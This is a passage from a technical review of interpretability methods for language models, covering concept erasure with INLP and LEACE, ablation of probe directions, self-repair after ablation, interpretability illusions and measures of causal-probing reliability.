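Probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage (p = 0.871), and Elazar and colleagues conclude that a good probe doesn't show that a property is important. But with only six properties, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so a moderate one is still possible. Phrase boundaries are better evidence for their conclusion. Probes could read them well above the 59% that guessing would give, yet erasing them slightly improved the model's predictions. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may still use the boundaries in earlier layers.

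The other properties are hard to compare because the ablations differ so much in size. Erasing grammatical relations deleted nearly all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing random directions was almost as harmful.

The kinds of errors are more informative. When BERT had to fill in a hidden word, erasing coarse part-of-speech information cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Losing part-of-speech information should cause this kind of error, whereas general damage would be less likely to turn grammatical words into nouns and verbs.

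Elazar and colleagues also erased the coarse part of speech at one layer and trained new probes on all the later layers. The later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the erasure was in one of the first seven layers and the word was visible, but 17 to 46 points when the erasure was in the second half of the network. A probe refit at the ablated layer can therefore fail to find the concept even though a later layer has restored it. Refitting probes at later layers as well would catch this.

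### Erasure with the smallest change

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier, trained with any of the usual losses, can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activation. Erasing a concept with K classes therefore takes at most K − 1 directions. For two classes, the LEACE method, which Fel and colleagues explain with patterns and filters, amounts to

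h′ = h − (f·(h − μ))v

where μ is the average activation, v is the difference between the class means, and f is the filter, scaled so that f·v = 1. Subtracting this term removes the whole difference between the class means.

An ordinary ablation moves each activation parallel to v, onto the plane perpendicular to v. This is the shortest way to reach that plane, but the activations can end up on a different one. Any plane works as long as the class means coincide, so LEACE uses the one that minimises the average squared change.

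In the earlier example with two entries for truth and geography, removing (1, 1) in the ordinary way moves two of the four activations by 2.83 and leaves the other two unchanged, for an average squared change of 4. LEACE erases truth equally well but moves all four by 1.41, for an average squared change of 2.

The difference is much larger in a real model. The paper repeated the experiment on BERT with 18 parts of speech. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left the part of speech partly readable, while LEACE removed 17 and erased it. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 for visible words, after subtracting the damage from removing random directions. The peak at layer 6 may therefore reflect how much INLP removed rather than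 where BERT uses the part of speech.

Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can apply it at every layer, a procedure the paper calls concept scrubbing. They work from the first layer to the last, fitting each erasure on activations that already reflect the earlier erasures. This stops later layers from restoring the concept in a form that a linear classifier can detect. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

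| Model | Intact | Random erasure | LEACE | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The paper presents these results as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech. The LLaMA results support this, but after scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted worse than a model that uses only how common each token is. Losing the part of speech can hardly explain that, so the scrubbing must also have disrupted something else.

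A refit check can also contradict LEACE because of how it scores the new probe. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal class means don't guarantee a chance-level AUROC, which depends only on ranking. Suppose four true statements have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 along a direction, and every false statement has the value 0. Both classes average zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But the true statement ranks higher in three quarters of the true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

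### What erasure costs the model

Jiang used INLP to test whether his models could still do their tasks once the concept was no longer readable. He removed up to 100 of the 128 dimensions at the first layer where a probe could read the concept well. The table shows the normalised drop in accuracy, where 1 means a fall to chance.

| Model | Parity, erased | Parity, random | Permutations, erased | Permutations, random |
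|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.945 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Mamba | 0.464 | 0.000 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.972 | 0.000 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| LSTM | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| GRU | 0.779 | 0.024 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

In nine of the ten cases, erasure reduced performance by between 0.78 and 0.98, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 0.039. Removing a single direction had reduced it by at most 0.049 on these tasks. An appendix gives higher figures for single directions on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so it is uncertain how much more effect erasure has than removing a single direction. The difference between erasure and removing random subspaces is much clearer.

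These large drops are weaker evidence about how the models work than they seem. For parity and permutations, the concept usually became readable only at the last layer, which is followed only by normalisation and a linear readout. A linear readout can hardly output a label that no linear classifier can read, so erasing the concept completely there was almost certain to ruin the model's performance. The results do confirm that the small drops from ablating single directions were misleading.

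Bracket depth is a better test because it was readable earlier, from the first layer in the transformer. Removing 100 random directions does so much damage on this task that Jiang compared the subspaces at 32 directions. Erasure reduced the transformer's performance by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for removing random directions. For the two Mamba versions, the reductions were 0.56 and 0.67, compared with 0.03 and 0.01. Removing random directions did more damage in the recurrent networks (0.28 in the LSTM and 0.14 in the GRU), so the evidence is weaker there.

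Most of the erasures were also incomplete. Probe accuracy fell to chance in every training run before the limit of 100 directions in only three of the 15 combinations of task and design. At the limit, a new probe for the parity LSTM was still 86% accurate, although the model had lost nearly all its accuracy. This matches the first row of the h = (y, y) table, where performance collapses while the concept is still readable. Mamba-2 has the cleanest results on parity and permutations, because its probes fell almost to chance.

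Jiang then tested two pretrained models, fine-tuned on the same tasks, and removed up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. On parity, performance fell by 0.71 for Pythia-160M and 0.89 for Mamba-130M, while removing random subspaces lowered it by only 0.02 and 0.01. Only 4 of the 16 runs on parity and bracket depth reached chance, so Jiang treats these drops as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. But the drops may overstate how much the models need parity itself, since 256 directions can carry other useful information. LEACE could erase parity with one direction and bracket depth with at most ten, so repeating the experiment with LEACE would largely avoid this problem.

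Pythia's results on parity also vary between training runs almost as widely as the small Mamba's, with a standard deviation of 0.35. In one run of the small Mamba, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe down to 51.4%, but the model lost no accuracy. This is surprising because the erasure was at the last layer, where the readout should have had nothing left to use. Normalisation, which divides by the activation's length, is nonlinear and may have made the remaining information readable again. Or the readout may use a direction that the probe's training missed.

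### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

Ablating only at the layer where a probe is most accurate may miss the layer where the model depends most on the probe's direction. Jiang trained a probe for bracket depth at every layer of three pretrained models and ablated each probe's direction at that layer.

| Model | Most accurate probe | Drop at that layer | Largest drop | Layer of largest drop |
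|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Layer 11 | 18.6% | 30.2% | 7 |
| Pythia-410M | Layer 22 | 3.8% | 21.2% | 9 |
| Mamba-130M | Layer 23 | 0.7% | 46.3% | 19 |

The best probes were about 99% accurate in all three models. In Mamba, removing the direction four layers before the best probe's layer nearly halved the accuracy above chance, while removing it at that layer had almost no effect. One possible reason is that later layers hold depth in more directions, so removing one has less effect.

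The gap depends partly on how the layer is chosen, because probes for Pythia-160M were close to their maximum from layer 6 onwards. Jiang's rule is to choose the earliest of the nearly tied layers. Under that rule, depth became readable between layers 6 and 10, depending on the run, and this range includes the layer with the largest drop. The drops also varied by about 20 points between runs. On parity and permutations, Pythia-160M had its best probe and its largest drop at the same layer.

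In BERT, the order is reversed. Probes identified parts of speech best in the earlier layers, but erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE did the most damage at layer 11. Probe accuracy therefore doesn't show whether erasure will do the most damage in an earlier or later layer than the one where the probe is most accurate, so it is safer to test every layer.

### Why the two bracket studies disagree

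Sharma and colleagues found that removing depth hardly affected their bracket models, but it severely damaged Jiang's. Both results can be correct because the models had different tasks. Jiang trained his to output the depth at every position. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict the next bracket and tested whether they chose the right bracket type, which depth doesn't determine.

Jiang tested directly how much the training target matters. He trained one group of models to output the type of the last open bracket and another to output the depth, using the same strings. He then probed both groups for the type, at positions where it couldn't be inferred from simpler cues such as the current token. In the third layer of the transformers, the probe was 96.1% accurate for models trained on type and 54.3% for models trained on depth, with chance at 50%. The difference disappeared at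 pretrained scale when he compared models with equal task accuracy, so it may apply only to small models.

The studies also removed different amounts of information. Sharma and colleagues ablated the single direction of their depth probe and did not report refitting a probe to check whether depth could still be decoded. Their models may not use depth to choose the bracket type, or depth may have survived the ablation.

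The bracket type almost certainly survived the ablation, which did comparatively little harm. Sharma and colleagues take the limited harm to mean that the model uses the type in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But the model computes its output from the residual stream, so if it still chose the right bracket, the stream must still have contained the type. With 20 bracket types, a linear probe can read up to 19 directions, and removing one would leave most of them.

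To settle the question about depth, an experimenter could use LEACE to erase depth from a model that predicts the next bracket, then confirm with new probes that no later layer restores it. The test should include positions where depth matters, such as those where the string is allowed to end.

### Later components that compensate

Even a complete erasure can have a small effect if later parts of the model compensate for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

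A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to that logit. Ablating a layer usually lowered the logit by less than this amount, even though later layers also lost an input they may need. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost direct effect. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can't explain this robustness because the model was trained without it.

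Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, defined self-repair for a single attention head as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. So a fixed correction, such as multiplying every effect by three, would not work.

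About 30% of this self-repair may have come from the final normalisation. Ablating a head usually shortens the activation, so dividing by its length enlarges everything that remains, including the other evidence for the right answer. Ablating one head of Pythia-160M had this effect on 91% of tokens when its output was replaced with output from other text, 99% when it was replaced with the mean, and 100% when it was replaced with zero.

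Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent repair is existing opposition that fades with the signal, not a reaction by later components to the damage. Of the 68 later units that responded reliably to the doses, 52 opposed the main neurons and 16 supported them. The model's weights alone also partly predicted the strength of each unit's response, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) likewise reports that layers correct earlier ones several times on nearly every token, without ablation.

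For an ablation score, both explanations have the same consequence, which is that the change in the output understates what the removed part normally contributes. A researcher can look for the components responsible with a method from Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The method starts from a set S of components that she already believes to be important. For every other component u, it measures the effect of ablating u twice, once in the intact model and once with S already removed:

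score(u) = effect of ablating u without S − effect of ablating u with S present

The effect is the average squared change in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. A backup might have an effect of 0.1 with S present and 1.5 with S removed, so its score is the difference, 1.4. A component with an effect of 2 in both cases scores zero, even if it is important.

Gong and colleagues tested the score on GPT-2 small, using the same kind of name-completion prompts as Li and Janson. Earlier research had identified three main attention heads that supply the name, along with eight backup heads. Ablating the three main heads changed the right name's 2.57-logit lead by only 0.28 logits. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

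The score separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 66.5% for the best method that examined only the intact model. To check that the result depended on which heads were removed, the experimenters repeated the test with 16 sets of three other heads, chosen because they were at similar depths and removing them did similar damage. The AUROC fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

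Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Their score compares only two states of the model, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds gradually, as Ahmad and colleagues describe. It also ranks components by how much their effect grows. If a component lowers the answer's logit by 2 in the intact model and stops doing so after the ablation, its effect shrinks to zero and its score is negative, even though the change helps preserve the answer. Large negative scores are therefore worth checking too.

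The published tests remove attention heads, but S could in principle be a probe direction. If the output barely changes even though the refit check shows that the concept is gone, the scores could indicate whether other heads have become more important.

### Concepts that linear erasure misses

INLP and LEACE remove only what a linear classifier can read. Suppose a model represents true statements as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and false ones as (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, and a logistic regression probe does no better than chance. But a statement is true exactly when the two entries in its representation have the same sign. A small MLP can learn this rule, and so can the MLPs in the model's later layers.

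Real activations can hide concepts in a similar way. Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors until a linear classifier could predict it with only 49.3% accuracy, but an MLP trained on the same erased vectors was 85.0% accurate. If a model had behaved the same with these vectors as with the originals, it could still have relied on gender.

Jiang also compared linear and MLP probes, and at the layers that mattered most the MLP was at most 0.75 points more accurate. But he made this comparison on intact activations, where the linear probes were already above 99% accurate, so the MLP could improve on them by less than one point. Training the MLP after the erasure is a more useful test. Because an MLP can memorise its training examples, this test also needs a control task like Hewitt and Liang's.

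Even if an MLP probe can't find the concept after the ablation, a different nonlinear probe might. Jiang cites a 2022 experiment in which one kind of nonlinear classifier could still read a concept that had been hidden from another kind. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, because a network could in principle store the concept in encrypted form. A language model is unlikely to do this, since its later layers have to read what the earlier ones write. For an ablation score, it may therefore be enough to show that a probe about as powerful as the layers after the ablation can no longer find the concept.

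## When the ablation changes something else

An ablation can have a large effect even if the model doesn't use the probed concept. The removed direction may also carry another concept that the model does use. Or the removal may produce an activation that never occurs in normal use, and the later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to the probed concept.

### Correlated concepts

Suppose a model answers "True" to familiar statements and "False" to unfamiliar ones, whether or not they are true. Its activations have two entries. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 1 for familiar statements and −1 for unfamiliar ones. The model's logit difference, "True" minus "False", is the second entry.

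A researcher trains a truth probe on data in which every true statement is familiar and every false one unfamiliar. Both entries of the activation predict the label perfectly, so a probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights weights them equally, giving w = (0.71, 0.71). Ablating w turns the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), and the model loses its preference for either answer. The researcher would conclude that the model depends on truth.

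Testing an unfamiliar true statement, (1, −1), would reveal the mistake. Here w·h is zero, so the ablation changes nothing and the model still answers "False".

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe is likely to use such extra features even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. In the worst case, removing the features the probe uses can destroy all the information the model needs for its task.

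A matched random control doesn't detect the problem, because a random direction carries little of either concept. More precise erasure helps protect concepts unrelated to the label. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that LEACE and removal of the class-mean direction are both more targeted than the original amnesic method. But LEACE would still erase familiarity, because familiarity predicts the label in this dataset. To separate truth from familiarity, the researcher has to balance the dataset by including familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths, as in the earlier geography example.

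### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how much an intervention changes the target concept and how much it changes other concepts. They measure both with validation probes, which are separate from the probe that guides the intervention and are trained only on intact activations.

The test case is subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", so the target concept is the grammatical number of the subject. The other concept is the number of the noun just before the verb, "cabinet", which the model should ignore. In the test data, this noun was singular in about 86% of the relevant sentences with a singular subject and 71% of those with a plural subject, so the two concepts are slightly correlated.

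Completeness measures how close the validation probe's reading of the target comes to the intended result. If the intervention is meant to remove a concept with two values, the probe should give each value a probability of 0.5. If p is the probability it gives one of them, then

completeness = 1 − |p − 0.5| / 0.5

A counterfactual intervention is meant to switch the concept to its other value instead. Its completeness is the probability the probe assigns to the new value.

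Selectivity measures how little the reading of the other concept changes. If the probe gives one value of that concept a probability of q before the intervention and q′ afterwards, then

selectivity = 1 − |q′ − q| / m

where m is the largest change possible from q, which is the larger of q and 1 − q. For concepts with more than two values, the total variation distance between the probe's two distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences) replaces the simple difference.

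Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose that before any intervention, the validation probes give a probability of 0.98 that the subject is plural and 0.90 that the other noun is singular. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| Intervention | Subject plural | Other noun singular | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
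|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal that changes nothing | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Mild removal | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Strong removal | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Switch to singular | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the second row, for example, 0.70 is 0.20 away from 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.20/0.5 = 0.60. The other noun's probability changes by 0.09 out of a possible 0.90, so selectivity is 1 − 0.09/0.90 = 0.90. The harmonic mean is low when either score is low, whereas an ordinary average would give the first row 0.52 even though that intervention did nothing.

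A validation probe stays fixed, as the language model does, so completeness can differ from the result of a refit check. For example, an ablation might make the probe read "singular" with full confidence for every sentence. The probe's output would then no longer distinguish singular from plural, but completeness would be zero because the reading is far from 0.5. Completeness can also be high when the model still has access to the concept, if the validation probe misses a second copy of it.

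### What the comparison found

Canby and colleagues compared six methods. Two of them, INLP and RLACE, remove a concept with linear operations. RLACE looks for the subspace whose removal does most to defeat a linear classifier. AlterRep, a linear counterfactual method, removes an activation's components along the directions found by INLP, then adds them back with the sign that matches the new value. With one direction and AlterRep's strength parameter set to 1, this is the same as ablating at α = 2 the activations on the wrong side of the probe's boundary and leaving the rest unchanged.

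The other three methods, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, are nonlinear and counterfactual. They come from research on fooling classifiers. FGSM changes every entry of the activation by the same amount, up or down, to push a nonlinear probe's prediction towards the new value. PGD does this in 40 smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

The validation probes were 97.3% accurate on the subject's number and 94.4% on the other noun's. The table shows each method's reliability in the final layer, at the strength that gave the highest value.

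| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

With every method, a stronger intervention was more complete but less selective. The loss of selectivity was small for the nonlinear methods, which were more reliable than the linear ones at every layer tested except BERT's last three.

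Counterfactual methods were generally more complete, while INLP and RLACE were more selective than complete. Neither approach was consistently more reliable. AlterRep was more reliable than INLP in BERT and GPT-2 but less reliable in all three Pythia models. Since every nonlinear method in the study is also counterfactual, the fairest test of nonlinearity compares FGSM with AlterRep, which is counterfactual but linear. FGSM was more reliable in four of the five models.

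The nonlinear methods' high scores may be misleading. An attack designed for one classifier often works on others trained on similar data, so the validation probe's output may change without the concept changing for the language model. Canby and colleagues repeated the comparison in two models with linear validation probes and found a similar ranking. This makes it less likely that the nonlinear methods scored higher only because the original validation probes were also nonlinear, but the attacks could still work on both types of probe.

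More complete interventions also tended to reduce the models' accuracy on the agreement task more. But in Pythia-160M, the nonlinear methods reduced accuracy most at strengths beyond the most reliable one, where they were almost complete but much less selective. Some of the extra loss of accuracy may therefore have come from changes to other information. A researcher who picked the strength with the largest effect on the output would have chosen one of these less selective settings.

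*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M on a wider range of grammatical tasks. It compares a new method, HDMI, with AlterRep, FGSM and PGD, but not with plain removal. HDMI was usually more reliable than the other three, although FGSM was more selective on a test with reflexive pronouns.

Selectivity is the more useful addition to an ablation score because it can show that a large drop in performance has another possible cause. But it only covers concepts that have a validation probe. The agreement study had a validation probe for only one concept, and about 83% of the sentences didn't contain the noun that concept concerns.

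### Activations the model never produces

An ablation can also mislead when it removes nothing but the intended concept. Suppose a model stores truth twice, so its activations are always (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and computes its logit difference as

h₂ − 3 × max(0, h₂ − h₁)

where h₁ and h₂ are the two entries. They are always equal in normal use, so the second term is zero and the model's answer comes from h₂ alone.

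For true statements, ablating the first entry turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). The second term is now −3, and the logit difference falls from 1 to −2. For false statements, (−1, −1) becomes (0, −1), the second term stays at zero, and the logit difference is still −1. The model now answers "False" to everything, and its accuracy falls to chance.

The ablation shows that the model does depend on h₁ matching h₂. But the model doesn't use h₁ to choose its answer. The drop comes from an operation that contributes nothing on any normal input.

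If an ablation changes only the answers to true statements, it may have changed something other than the concept, because losing the concept should move answers to both true and false statements towards indecision. One of Tiwari and colleagues' ablations changed answers almost only from "True" to "False". That doesn't prove the ablation had this problem, since a model that already leans towards "False" would show the same pattern when it loses information about truth.

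Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that common interventions often move activations away from those the model normally produces. They call the change harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the model's behaviour, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. Distance from normal activations is therefore not enough to judge an ablation, because a small change in a sensitive direction can do more harm than a large one that has no effect on later layers.

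Ablating a random direction of matched size can show that a layer is fragile in general. But a random direction is unlikely to activate the same pathway as the probe direction, so this test can miss a problem like the one in this example. A researcher can also check whether the ablation pushes any units in later layers to values they never take on ordinary text.

### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes a way for this to happen with a direction that seems to meet every requirement. Its example is a network that copies its input x to its output, using three hidden units:

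h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first unit holds the input, but the output does not depend on that unit, so the paper calls it disconnected. The second would affect the output strongly, but it is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Now take the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two units. The paper patches along it, which means replacing an activation's component along v with the component from another input. Suppose the network is processing x = 1, with h = (1, 0, 1), and the other input is 5, with h = (5, 0, 5). The components along v are 0.71 and 3.54, and replacing the first with the second gives

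h′ = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the network had received 5 as its input, even though v doesn't include the third unit. The intervention takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and writes part of it into the dormant unit, which changes the output.

The same thing happens with ablation. Removing the component along v from (1, 0, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output is −1 + 1 = 0. For any x, the ablated activation is (x/2, −x/2, x) and the output is zero, just as it would be if we ablated the third unit. A probe that reads v can predict x perfectly, but ablating either of the first two units by itself doesn't change the output.

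The paper then looks for such directions in GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model completes a sentence with one of two names. Some attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and later heads use it to find the other name. The experimenters searched for a direction that switches this position, both inside the MLP of the layer between the two groups of heads and in the residual stream after it. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output.

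An MLP multiplies its hidden units by a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 of the dimensions inside the MLP have no effect on its output. The experimenters split the direction they had found into a part within these disconnected dimensions and the rest. For the residual stream, they counted a dimension as disconnected if the three main heads that supply the name don't read it. The table shows how much of the right name's logit lead each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

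| What the patch replaced | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP direction behaves like v in the small network. It removes almost half of the lead, but most of that effect disappears without the disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part. In another test, the experimenters replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so that effect can't be evidence of what the MLP had learned.

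### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the claim that these effects are illusions and regard them as facts about how a network spreads information over many units. Real activations vary in many directions, including some that later layers ignore, so even a direction that correctly describes the computation will usually have a disconnected part.

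They make the point with the same small network. The original paper considers the third unit, (0, 0, 1), faithful. Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect survives, so this direction looks like an illusion by the original paper's test.

This result depends on the length of the remainder, which is 0.45. The original paper defines patching for directions of length one. Scaled to that length, the remainder is (0, 0.89, 0.45). Patching then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the whole effect remains. Rescaling therefore closes the gap in this network, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the gap larger.

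This doesn't show that the test works, though, because the misleading direction v passes it too. v keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling, more than the faithful direction does, and all of its effect with rescaling. The network's output is a single number, so only one direction affects it, and removing the disconnected part of either v or the third unit leaves that same direction. The small network shows how the problem arises, but it is too simple to show whether the test can detect it.

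The original paper concedes in a footnote that the labels are partly artificial here, because rotating the hidden units makes v the faithful direction and turns the others into a disconnected and dormant pair. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two equally valid ways. The original paper argues that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix units from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Whether v is an illusion therefore depends on whether the division of the model into components is meaningful, as it is for someone who wants to know what a particular MLP contributes.

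Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the answer to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They add that measuring an effect as a fraction of the logit lead can exaggerate it, because a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the lead without changing the model's behaviour.

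The second objection is weak for this task. Removing 46.7% of the right name's average lead lowers it by about 1.6 logits, which divides the odds by about five. But the low flip rate matters, because it means the MLP direction alone could not have been mistaken for the main mechanism.

Their criticism of another experiment is stronger. The original paper also found directions in GPT-2 XL that change a fact, for example from "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". It fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only produce one particular answer. The name experiment avoided this by testing on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

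The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they flipped about 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP, and they also concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about position. The original paper shows that a direction can be readable and affect the output without being part of the route the model normally uses. According to the reply, a direction isn't misleading just because part of it is disconnected. Neither paper shows how often a probe direction in the residual stream has the problem the original paper describes.

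### How far the argument applies to ablation

Patching and ablation can give very different results for the same direction. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) compares them in a simplified model where components add their outputs to the residual stream and a linear readout determines the decision. In the notation used earlier, ablation changes the logit by −(w·h)(u·w), while patching changes it by (w·h_other − w·h)(u·w).

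Patching depends on the difference in a component between two inputs, while ablation depends on the component's size on one input. Either can therefore have a large effect when the other has none. If the component is 5 on both inputs, patching does nothing and ablation can change the output a lot. If it is 0 on the current input and 5 on the other, ablation does nothing and patching can have a large effect.

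Khemais points out that ablation can understate a component's importance even when no backup takes over. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 to a logit difference, so the total is −1 and the model answers "False". On another input, each contributes 1. Copying either component from that input changes the total to 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating either one only raises the total to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Khemais's ablations edit a model's weights, but in this simplified setting the edit removes one term from the residual stream, as ablating a direction does.

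The dormant-pathway argument also applies to zero ablation, which is the same as patching from an input whose component is zero. The small network shows that the argument requires nothing else. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also reports a case of removal in GPT-2 XL, where the experimenters subtracted (v·h)v inside the MLP, with v chosen to imitate an edit to a stored fact. After they took out the disconnected part of v, the intervention had almost no effect, with every score below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. But these vectors didn't have length one, so the removal could be much stronger than an ordinary ablation.

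This problem should arise less with probe directions in the residual stream, for two reasons. First, the paper studied one layer of GPT-2 small and found no direction in the residual stream after it that all later attention heads ignore. Second, everything earlier layers have computed at a given token has to pass through the stream, so information at that token can't bypass the ablation the way it can bypass an MLP, though it can still arrive from other tokens.

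The other reason is how researchers find the direction. DAS selects directions that change the output, so it will include a dormant direction if that helps. A probe learns only to predict labels, and a direction that barely varies doesn't help with that. But because the direction barely varies, the training data also do little to determine its weight in the probe. If the probe has no penalty on large weights, or if standardisation magnifies entries that hardly vary, the probe's direction can include a dormant part by accident. Class-mean directions are less likely to include one, because a direction along which the class averages don't differ contributes nothing to them.

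### A truth direction that isn't about truth

An ablation can also act on a pathway the model normally uses and still support the wrong description of the information in that pathway. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* studies three language models that check whether arithmetic is correct. It uses DAS to find a subspace that can steer a model's wrong verdicts towards the right ones, so the subspace appears to represent whether the arithmetic is correct.

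But on new examples, a probe reading this subspace predicted the true answer no better than chance, while another probe predicted the model's own answer perfectly. The subspace therefore carried the model's answer rather than the true one. When the models reasoned step by step, their answers improved, and they reached them without using the subspace.

If a probe can read the model's verdict perfectly from the subspace, a truth probe could always do as well as the model by repeating that verdict. A truth probe at chance therefore implies that the model was also close to chance on those examples. Truth and verdict are easiest to tell apart in this situation. On problems the model usually gets right, both probes would have scored well, and ablating the subspace would have looked like strong evidence that the model uses a representation of truth.

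The same confusion can affect an ablation score. Many truth probes are trained on simple statements that the model judges correctly, so the probe direction may represent the answer the model is about to give. Ablating it will change the output, but that change is weak evidence about whether the model represents truth. A researcher can check for this by including statements that the model gets wrong. Tiwari and colleagues similarly separated truth from the model's answer by instructing their model to answer incorrectly.

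### Moving an operation to another prompt

If a component carries certain information, copying its activation into another prompt should transfer that information. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests this for attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts ask for simple operations on numbers, digits, dates and times, such as adding or subtracting clock times.

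Each set of heads faces four tests:

1. Ablating the heads should harm one type of task more than the others.
2. A linear probe should be able to read the task or operation from their activations.
3. Putting the original activations back should repair the damage.
4. Copying the activations into a prompt that asks for a different operation should push the answer towards the original operation.

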